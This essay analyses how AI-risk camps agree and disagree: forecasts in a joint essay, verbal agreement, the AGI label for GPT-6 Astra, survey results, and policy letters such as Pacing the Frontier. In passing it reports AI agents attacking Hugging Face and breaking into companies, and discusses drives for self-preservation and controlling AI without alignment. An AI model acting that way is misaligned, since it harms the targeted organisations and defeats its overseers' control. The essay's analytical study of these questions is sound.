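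A less noticed forecast also looks doubtful. Under their first point, both teams wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and could not operate autonomously for long periods. They did not define "long", but Anthropic's research agents worked on alignment problems for up to 48 hours in 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days in July. Both teams also expected AI to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so". METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits that forecast if a doubling is not dramatic, which the two teams might now dispute.

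By contrast, the economy still looks much as they expected. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is quick for a new technology, but most firms still don't use AI. The forecast that people will still do most jobs in early 2029 is on track, with more than two years to go. So is the forecast that strong AGI will not have arrived by then, although Kokotajlo may no longer hold it, since he now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

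In their forecast about everyday tasks, both teams wrote that none of them would be very surprised if, by the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They had in mind a system that usually succeeds but sometimes gets lost, fails to book and then claims that it did. Nobody can judge the forecast yet, and an average success rate reveals little about such rare failures. Even if AI books every flight perfectly, that would not strictly contradict the forecast, because the teams said only that they would not be very surprised by failure.

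### Why opponents can be wrong together

Opponents who agree are unlikely to share the bias of one camp, which makes their agreement worth more than agreement among allies. How much more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each team is wrong about 30% of yes-or-no forecasts. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree the chance of error falls to

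0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

If both teams rely on the same evidence and always err together, the chance of error stays at 30% even when they agree. The two teams read the same papers, tried the same models in 2025 and saw the same failures, so their agreement on the forecast about science may not make it more likely to be right.

Participants in the 2023 study also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median probability was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. OpenAI's manuscripts, if they prove correct, suggest that both forecasts were much too low. The sceptics were closer, though an outsider might have expected the opposite given their low estimate of catastrophe. Both groups said the answer would hardly affect their view of catastrophe, so sharing a large error about capabilities might not bring them closer to agreement.

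### Why the long-term dispute survives

Evidence can favour one theory over another only if the theories predict different things. If both teams give an event a 90% chance and it happens, neither theory becomes more likely relative to the other. The workshop found no near-term disagreements, and the 2023 study found no strong cruxes. These are therefore much the same result, though the methods differed. In both cases, people whose long-term forecasts were far apart expected fairly similar things to happen soon, or disagreed about what those things would mean.

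In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two positions as complete worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence, rather than two ends of a scale. Someone who takes half of each may therefore end up with beliefs that contradict one another. For example, the *AI 2027* team expects explosive change because AI will improve its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the system, in institutions, laws and the slow work of adoption, so a better design cannot remove them. A middle position would need a self-improving system that half escapes those limits, and neither theory describes one. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, their whole view is probably wrong.

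The two sides disagree about what the cruxes are. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as central and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They had said little about it because they think it would not lead to superintelligence even if it happened. When the *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, they decline, because they think the future depends too much on human choices for such scenarios to mean anything. They also think it is possible, and not especially hard, to control AI without solving alignment, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects such controls to fail as systems become superhuman.

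This account is persuasive about why an average of the two views is a poor guide, but less so as a reason to expect a permanent stalemate, because the worldviews make some different predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander saw no reason why humans should be close to the limit at forecasting. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) casts some early doubt on the prediction about persuasion. It found AI more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not refute the prediction, because giving may not have been against the donors' interests. But this is a near-term disagreement that evidence could settle, and the teams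 did not include it among their eleven points. Both teams wrote that they were working on measures to show which future is arriving.

### Who took part, and how they wanted to appear

The people in these projects were not typical of their camps. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for being collaborative as well as for disagreeing, and they invited only people whose forecasts were below 1% or expected to be above 10%. This selection determined the size of the initial gap, so the gap can't be used to judge how divided AI researchers are in general. Groups chosen for extreme answers also tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, which may account for some of the concerned group's small decline. With 11 people on each side, a few different recruits could have changed the ranking of many cruxes.

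The joint essay had a different gap, as it had no contributor who, like Yann LeCun, puts the chance of catastrophe near zero. The worried side was well represented, since the *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are AI sceptics, and suggest that readers looking for a moderate position may find that theirs already is one. If they are right, the essay records an agreement between a worried team and a moderate team, and adding a stronger sceptic might reduce what they agree on.

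People who collaborate in public also want to look reasonable. For the concerned side, this means admitting that the worst may not come soon, and for the other side, that AI is important. Phrases such as "it is possible" and "none of us would be that surprised" let both sides do this without conceding much. The wish to look reasonable could make contributors appear to agree more than they privately do, especially when they have to agree on every sentence. The reservations are therefore the most believable part of the essay, since insisting on them did nothing to make the two teams look more united.

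The 2023 participants were freer to disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues published their comments under aliases and paid them for their time whether or not they changed their minds. They still had some reason to name a crux, because someone whom no evidence could persuade looks dogmatic. Yet on many questions the typical sceptic reported that the answer would make no difference, and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics. People who mainly wanted to please would have given more agreeable answers, so the failure to converge is probably genuine.

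## The same words used for different claims

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team rewrote their joint essay until each of them could accept every sentence. Most agreement about AI is more casual. When a survey respondent ticks "agree", or a minister agrees with an expert's warning, nobody checks whether both sides have the same claim in mind.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess used the term pseudo-agreement for cases where people accept the same words but understand them differently. Naess (2005), in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, imagines one person making a claim to another, who answers "yes" or "certainly" or just nods. The listener has accepted whatever they took the sentence to mean. If they misunderstood it, the two may agree only on the wording.

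In *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, Koch (2025) describes two prime ministers discussing political changes in a third country that belongs to their trading union. One welcomes the changes and says they demand "a strong signal", meaning economic benefits. The other, who dislikes the changes, agrees but means sanctions. Koch argues that such agreement hinders joint action because it encourages the two sides to act at cross purposes. It is also harder to notice than a misunderstanding that starts a quarrel, because people who agree usually have no reason to ask what the other means.

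### Banning the word

The best-known test for such misunderstandings comes from work on disputes. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts with an old puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always facing him from the far side. Does he go round the squirrel? He does if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it. He does not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. The people arguing agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, so their dispute is verbal: it arises wholly because they disagree about what an expression means. Chalmers suggests finding such disputes as follows:

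1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence without it on which the two sides still disagree, and which would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute has some substance. If there is none, it is probably wholly verbal.

One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to stop using the word and see whether any disagreement remains. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet", whereas people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. The test can fail for very basic words such as "good", because a language may have no other way to express the disagreement.

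Chalmers's test for verbal disputes also works for verbal agreement, which he mentions only in passing. Each side restates what it accepted without using the shared word, precisely enough to say what would make the claim false, and then judges the other side's version. The agreement is real if both sides accept both versions, and at least partly verbal if either rejects the other's.

The reversed test needs one precaution, because people who mean the same thing by a sentence can still hold different beliefs about related matters. Asking each person what would make them take the sentence back separates its meaning from those beliefs. For example, if someone would still say "alignment is unsolved" after every chatbot had behaved perfectly for a year, their claim is about something other than chatbots.

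### Four sentences that both camps accept

The table applies the reversed test to four common sentences. Not everyone in a camp holds the reading listed for that camp, and some people hold both readings.

| Shared sentence | Reading common among the concerned | Reading common among the less worried | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved | Nobody knows how to make a system that outthinks its overseers pursue the goals they intend | Today's systems still do things that their developers did not want | Whether good safeguards would be enough to let a company build far more capable systems |
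| Progress is rapid | AI systems are gaining abilities that will soon transform the world | AI systems are gaining abilities, which the world will absorb slowly | Whether people will still outperform AI in many jobs in 2036 |
| AI could be catastrophic | A system acting against human intentions could kill or disempower everyone | People could do enormous damage with AI, suddenly or gradually | Whether vetting the users of dangerous features removes most of the danger |
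| We should take safety seriously | Developers should not build more powerful systems until they can show that these are safe | Developers should test their products and fix the faults they find | Whether to delay a stronger model that has no known serious fault |

"Alignment is unsolved" can refer to current models, to methods for aligning superhuman ones, or to whether a method will be found in time. In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team jointly describe the alignment of current systems as unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor are not making that claim about superintelligence, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If companies had good safeguards in 2030 but still no method for aligning superhuman systems, the *AI 2027* team would have a strong reason to oppose building such systems, because it expects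 the safeguards to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would not have that reason, because they think people can control AI without aligning it.

The ban has to cover "superhuman" as well, because Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure whenever the new sentence contains another suspect word. When Scott Alexander discussed how far AI could surpass people at forecasting, he treated human ability as a product of evolution. Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. A program that beats every unaided forecaster is superhuman in Alexander's sense, but to be superhuman in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, it would also have to beat a trained team with good software.

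The sentence about rapid progress passes the test best. Both camps accept that AI systems can do much more than they could a year ago, and both would withdraw the sentence if that stopped being true. Listeners misunderstand it when they take "progress" to mean change in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" eerily accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast of slow change does not assume that capabilities will stall, so they found it strange that interest in their work surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. In Asterisk, they say they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. By 2036,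 at least one of these forecasts should look much worse than it does now.

People who say "AI could be catastrophic" may mean that criminals could use it to cause a catastrophe or that the system itself could cause one. OpenAI gives only a small group of vetted users access to the most dangerous cyber capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Someone who fears criminals can see this restriction as a large part of the solution. It does little to address fears about the system itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside user to vet.

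Hardly anybody opposes taking safety seriously, so people who say they support it may want different things. Field found that only 17% of AI experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Respondents from industry rejected the statement slightly more firmly than safety researchers did, averaging 1.86 against 2.14 on the five-point scale. The groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance. But it would make sense if people in industry were thinking of tests that catch faults before customers do, while some safety researchers were thinking of work that is meant to slow things down. The employees of AI companies who asked for a global slowdown in July 2026 also wanted safety taken seriously, but few product testers would mean a slowdown by that phrase. Short public statements are often deliberately worded to allow both readings.

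### What Field's majority agreed to

In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is the clearest example of a large majority agreeing with an unclear claim. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the theory behind the fear of misaligned AI, including its central idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and avoid being shut down.

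According to Field's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, however, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Even so, many in the majority cannot have based their concern on a theory they knew by that name.

Respondents who didn't know the term may still have reached the same idea. Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed with this while knowing little or nothing about the term. Familiarity with a term is therefore an imperfect test of whether someone understands the argument.

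The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, again assuming that the same people rated them. Most stories of an AI takeover feature AGI, so these respondents must mostly take "catastrophic risks" to mean something else.

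Field found that answers tended to fall into two outlooks. People who see AI as a *controllable tool* tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expect drives for self-preservation and put more weight on safety research. Agreement that researchers should be concerned belongs to the second outlook, but the 77% who agreed must include many people who hold some beliefs from the first. For example, 35% thought that people can always turn off misbehaving AI, so at least 12% thought this and also wanted researchers to be concerned.

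Some respondents described what they saw as the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that people can turn off AI systems that behave badly. Another thought the risk comes from slow harms to society, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons, and not from rogue AI. A third considered corporations that use AI unethically a more pressing danger than evil AI. Field selected these answers, so they do not show how common each view is. But even if all three agreed that researchers should be concerned, they would be asking for very different work.

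Field suggests that scepticism may reflect unfamiliarity with the safety literature more than disagreement with its premises. If so, education could turn some of the verbal agreement into real agreement. The evidence for Field's suggestion is thin. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But worry can also lead people to read the literature, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

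Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None clearly changed what people believed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of education, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

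The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how facts and words can mix in a single argument. At the model's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Huang gave no definition, Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports, and had already made the same claim in March, months before Astra came out, as described by Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

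Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of today's AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare that AGI had arrived. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, is closer to Huang's view. It says Huang's post sounded like marketing but accuses independent experts of making the criteria for AGI stricter, because several of Marcus's conditions seem to describe superintelligence.

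For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends replacing X with numbered terms, one for each definition. Four definitions of AGI matter here. Forrester's criteria, as summarized in Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, are learning, collaboration and building tools. OpenAI's charter, according to Business Standard, requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus emphasise flexibility in the real world in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The fourth definition is "strong AGI", from the joint essay in Asterisk.

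| Term | What the system must do | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-1 (Forrester) | Learn, collaborate and build tools, under close supervision | Yes, but only just, in Forrester's view |
| AGI-2 (OpenAI's charter) | Work with great autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Nobody has shown that it does |
| AGI-3 (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Cope flexibly with the real world | No, in Marcus's view |
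| AGI-4 (the joint essay) | Match the best people at learning, adapting and working alone, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply | Very doubtful |

Much of the disagreement over Astra disappears if the word "AGI" is left out. Forrester's analysts concede that Astra learns only within a single session and collaborates unreliably, according to Diario TI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and says that multiple reports suggest a genuine advance. Both sides could accept that Astra does remarkably well in unfamiliar puzzle games but still needs close supervision at work.

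The rest of the dispute is about facts. Marcus suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's results could support either optimism or pessimism. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer but only 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on professional work, so whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI remains an open question, as EconoTimes (2026) notes. The AGI Society reviewed the published evidence and found it insufficient, and it distinguished abilities nobody has tested from abilities Astra lacks.

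Marcus also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI will manage ten difficult tasks. On the day Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. He and Brundage can settle the bet without agreeing on what AGI is, which makes it more useful than another exchange about the label, though Forrester may be right that success would require more than AGI.

Disputes about a word can still matter. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where what a word covers has practical consequences, and words such as "terrorism" that change how people react. "AGI" also changes how people react, and in the joint essay it functions partly like a term in a contract, since Narayanan and Kapoor would count strong AGI within a decade against their view. Huang's announcement does not oblige them to concede anything, because Astra falls well short of the essay's definition.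 The two sides could still disagree about whether a system meets that definition, because Narayanan and Kapoor think of AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. If a future system passed every laboratory test, the *AI 2027* team might call it strong AGI while Narayanan and Kapoor did not.

Agreement on what to call AGI would not settle what to do about it either. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day that Huang said AGI had arrived and promised 400,000 more AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

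### What vague agreement can still support

Few people have an exact claim in mind when they tick a box. A policymaker can still learn something from a vague sentence, as long as she takes from it only what all its readings have in common.

To find this common content, list the readings that people might plausibly have in mind and look for the strongest claim that follows from every one of them. If one reading implies the other, the common content is simply the weaker reading. People who use "not negligible" to mean at least 1% and at least 50% agree on at least 1%. If neither implies the other, the common content joins them with "or":

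common content = reading 1 or reading 2

This claim is true if either reading is true, so anyone who accepts either reading has to accept it, and it is at least as probable as each of them.

Field's 77% majority supports a broad claim, but it doesn't show which risks respondents had in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of respondents meant that researchers should be concerned about misaligned AI, 37% meant misuse or gradual damage to society, and nobody meant both. Neither concern would have a majority, but a government could still cite the 77% as agreeing that researchers should be concerned about at least one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. If it cited the 77% in support of measures against rogue AI, it would nearly double the 40% who were concerned about that risk.

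The four shared sentences have common content too:

- **Alignment is unsolved.** Developers cannot guarantee the behaviour of all the systems they have built or are trying to build. This is a reason not to rely on good behaviour alone.
- **Progress is rapid.** AI systems can do considerably more each year, so governments need staff who keep track of them.
- **AI could be catastrophic.** There is at least one route from AI to mass deaths or comparable damage. This supports preparations that help whatever the cause, such as reporting incidents and protecting hospitals from cyberattacks.
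- **We should take safety seriously.** Developers should look for serious faults before releasing a system and deal with those they find.

These claims are modest and will disappoint anyone who wants a mandate for drastic action. They are still worth more than the agreement between Koch's prime ministers, who share only the view that they should do something. Koch distinguishes readings that merely differ from readings that conflict, and the prime ministers' readings conflict because nobody can reward and punish a country with the same signal. Most of the readings in the AI debate merely differ. A person can fear both terrorists and rogue systems, and can want defences against both. The exception is "we should take safety seriously". Its two readings are compatible while a company is testing a new model, but they conflict over whether the company may release it if the tests have found nothing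 seriously wrong and the company still cannot show that the model is safe.

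## Agreeing on policy for different reasons

People can want the same law for different reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how judges routinely agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principle.

Suppose a city bans a peaceful march because many residents find its message offensive, and three judges hear the marchers' appeal. One judge values free speech because democracy needs open debate, another because people have a right to express themselves, and the third because argument helps people find the truth. All three can rule that a city may not ban a peaceful march for being offensive. If they first had to agree on what free speech is for, the ruling might take years.

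Sunstein notes that people who disagree about an abstraction can move to something more particular. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures from 1994, he argues that the same approach works outside the courts. For example, some people support laws that protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, while others want stable ecosystems or hope that rare plants will yield medicines.

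People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about how it applies. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract formulas such as "equality under the law". People who write a constitution need such formulas because they cannot foresee every case. But two people can support equality under the law and still disagree about whether a university may favour minority applicants. Agreements about AI include both kinds, and a legislator can learn much more about what to do from the particular ones.

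### Rawls's consensus and a mere truce

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how citizens with incompatible religions and moral philosophies could support the same basic rules of a free society for generations. His answer was that each group could endorse a shared political principle for reasons that come from its own moral outlook. Devout believers may support religious freedom because they think forced faith is worthless, and atheists may support it because they think people should run their own lives.

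Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, or mere truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that rulers should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win, and either would have had reason to stop once it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus would survive such a shift in power because each side supports the principle for its own sake.

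Sunstein's idea fits most AI policy better than Rawls's. Rawls was looking for lasting principles of justice that people with conflicting moral views could share. The two AI camps mostly want the same things, since both want to avoid a catastrophe and get the technology's benefits. They disagree mainly about probabilities, and new evidence may change their estimates. They need to agree on policies such as reporting rules, which a legislature can revise in a few years. Rawls's idea is more useful where the camps disagree about values, such as how much the lives of distant generations matter compared with harm to people alive today.

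An incompletely theorized agreement can be only a truce, because Sunstein's definition doesn't require the parties to have moral reasons. It is therefore worth applying to any agreement about AI Rawls's test of whether each party would still keep to it if that party became the stronger side.

### Stix and Maas's proposal

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. At the time, the field seemed divided between people who worked on visible harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worried about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different reasons.

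They argued that such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent, and they thought both conditions held for AI. They also assumed that a united group of experts has more influence than several quarrelling ones, because policymakers may treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. They expected AI policy to become harder to change as companies, officials and the public settled into fixed views of it.

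Three cases from other technologies support their argument:

- **Nanotechnology.** In 2003 the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in public about what the technology could do. The quarrel reduced the field to a caricature and, in Stix and Maas's view, wasted a chance to involve politicians in developing it responsibly.
- **Recombinant DNA.** In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for experiments that combine genes from different organisms. Their openness informed the political debate that followed.
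- **Missile defence.** In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists united against systems for shooting down nuclear missiles. They kept to concrete policy goals, built links with Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

These cases are good evidence that a united field can influence policy, but weaker evidence that it can do so when its members agree for different reasons. The biologists at Asilomar largely had the same worry, that an experiment might release a dangerous organism. The missile case is closer to agreement for different reasons, because people from different disciplines united around one goal. Three chosen examples also cannot show how often united experts fail, or how often a public quarrel leads to better policy.

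Stix and Maas suggest several areas where the two groups could cooperate, including norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, defences against disinformation, and protection from hidden manipulation. Both groups can support the same disclosure rules on manipulation for different reasons. Someone worried about the present may support them because companies and governments already use opaque systems to steer behaviour, while someone worried about the distant future may fear that one generation will use such technology to fix its values permanently.

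Some people refuse to join a call for a measure they like because they object to the reasons given for it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but that its talk of powerful future minds was harmful because it distracted from what companies were doing to people now. An agreement that gave no reasons would avoid this objection, but people who organise letters usually want to give theirs.

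Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down when AI or its effects change, and that nobody may know in advance where it will break. It may also be only a stopgap, and settling for it early could end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Careless drafting may produce a vague principle such as "responsible AI development" instead of a policy. They call that the worst of both worlds, because the groups would have stopped debating their differences without gaining anything concrete.

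### What people have signed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority but proposed no specific measures. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and hire independent auditors. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The statement had made extinction a respectable subject for politicians, which was much of its purpose, but it did not indicate how its signatories would respond to a law.

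Some of these supporters tend not to sign more specific statements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a later letter from the Future of Life Institute with more than 50,000 signatories. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The heads of the three companies did not sign it.

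*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement by employees of leading AI companies, is more specific than the 2023 sentence and less demanding than a ban. It warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. That description is more accurate than the coverage in the Los Angeles Times and in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which presented the statement as a call to slow down.

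The signatories' comments show why so many could accept this wording. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories and 70 comments. The table gives six of their reasons.

| Signatory | Reason for signing |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | Companies are in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The pace is not yet dangerous but could become so |
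| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt needs careful planning |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power, and early work could produce better ones |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | Society may need time, but the United States should keep its lead |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | AI threatens jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety |

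Gao and Sawyer might vote differently on an actual slowdown, but they can sign the same statement because it calls for developing the tools for one and leaves the decision to use them for later. Dawn Song of Meta makes this distinction in her comment and adds that nobody could safely invent such tools in the middle of a crisis.

The comments come from only about 6% of the signatories, and all the signatories work in the industry. Nearly half worked for Anthropic. The statement therefore shows agreement among people in AI companies who have different worries, but it isn't evidence of what academic sceptics think.

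Some of the agreement is also only in the wording. Lauren Deason of Meta supports the effort but says it needs to be much clearer about what the ability to pace AI means. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down would mean moving effort into safety research without reducing the pace of research and development. If a government built a system to limit how much computing power each company may use, Gao would get roughly what he wants, but Atwood did not ask for such a system.

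### A truce between competitors

The companies' position is closer to Rawls's truce. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the standard puzzle of game theory. In the version that fits here, each company ranks the possible outcomes in this order:

1. Its rivals slow down and it does not.
2. Everybody slows down.
3. Nobody slows down.
4. It slows down and its rivals do not.

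Each company prefers to keep going, whatever its rivals do. If they all act on that preference, none of them slows down, even though each would prefer that they all did. A promise to slow down does not solve the problem, because each company would gain by breaking it. A reliable way to check on rivals might, since each company could then slow down only for as long as the others did.

This explains why the statement calls for technical tools, and why the resulting agreement could be fragile. A company that supported joint pacing only because it feared falling behind would have less reason to support it once far ahead. Many signatories also have moral reasons, but they signed as individuals and do not decide what their employers do.

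In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the leading companies to work together to pace development. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. thezvi endorsed the employees' request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and would go somewhat further. Neither can cite the July signatures as support for these stronger positions, since Hadfield and Sawyer signed too.

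### Agreement on long lists and on better evidence

In the 2023 survey *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for their views on 50 measures that companies trying to build AGI might take. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI companies could jointly pause their work, reports that 98% of the respondents agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

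The second figure is remarkable, but its meaning depends heavily on how respondents read "sufficiently". Someone who would pause over a model that could help a novice make a virus can agree, and so can someone who would pause only over one that could take over a country. Respondents could also support all 50 measures without saying which they would give up if a company had the staff for only ten, so their support doesn't show which measures matter most to them. Real events are a harder test than a survey. Axios reports that OpenAI did pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but by then the agents had already broken into at least two companies.

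Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues sought a different kind of agreement in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. The contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Dawn Song, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The group wants policy to rest on evidence and to produce more of the evidence that is missing. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith.

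Both camps have a reason to support these measures, as they do with better tests, because each can hope the evidence will prove it right. Such agreements may therefore help settle the underlying dispute, which partly answers Stix and Maas's worry that a practical agreement could end the debate too early.

Opponents have also agreed on disclosure and whistleblower protection. In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, and the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who had opposed it, published a joint article in TIME. They proposed that leading companies disclose the capabilities of new systems, the goals they train those systems to pursue and their case that the systems are safe, and that the law protect employees who report dangerous practices. Someone who fears a secret intelligence explosion wants employees to be able to warn the world about one, while someone who distrusts regulators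 may like the same law because it gives the government information without giving it control over research.

### Why each camp wants independent audits

In their joint essay, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams support independent audits, which are inspections by outsiders with access to a company's systems and records. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of experts also supported audits. The camps' general views suggest that they want audits for different reasons.

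| Camp | Reason for an audit | What the auditor should examine |
|---|---|---|
| People who fear losing control of AI | A company in a race has a motive to overlook signs of misalignment | Models inside the company, before release |
| People who see AI as a normal technology | Test scores and company claims are poor guides to how products perform | Products in use, and reports of accidents |
| People concerned with present harms | Faulty systems can deny people jobs, loans or benefits | Effects on the people the systems make decisions about |
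| Sceptics who distrust forecasts | Other safety-critical industries have to prove their claims to outsiders | The evidence behind each safety claim |
| Employees who want less of a race | Common rules stop rivals from gaining by cutting corners | Whether every leading company meets the same standard |

The reasons are compatible, so all five groups could vote for a law that requires audits. They agree less in the third column. An auditor with a limited budget cannot spend the same month examining an unreleased model and tracking how a hiring tool treats applicants.

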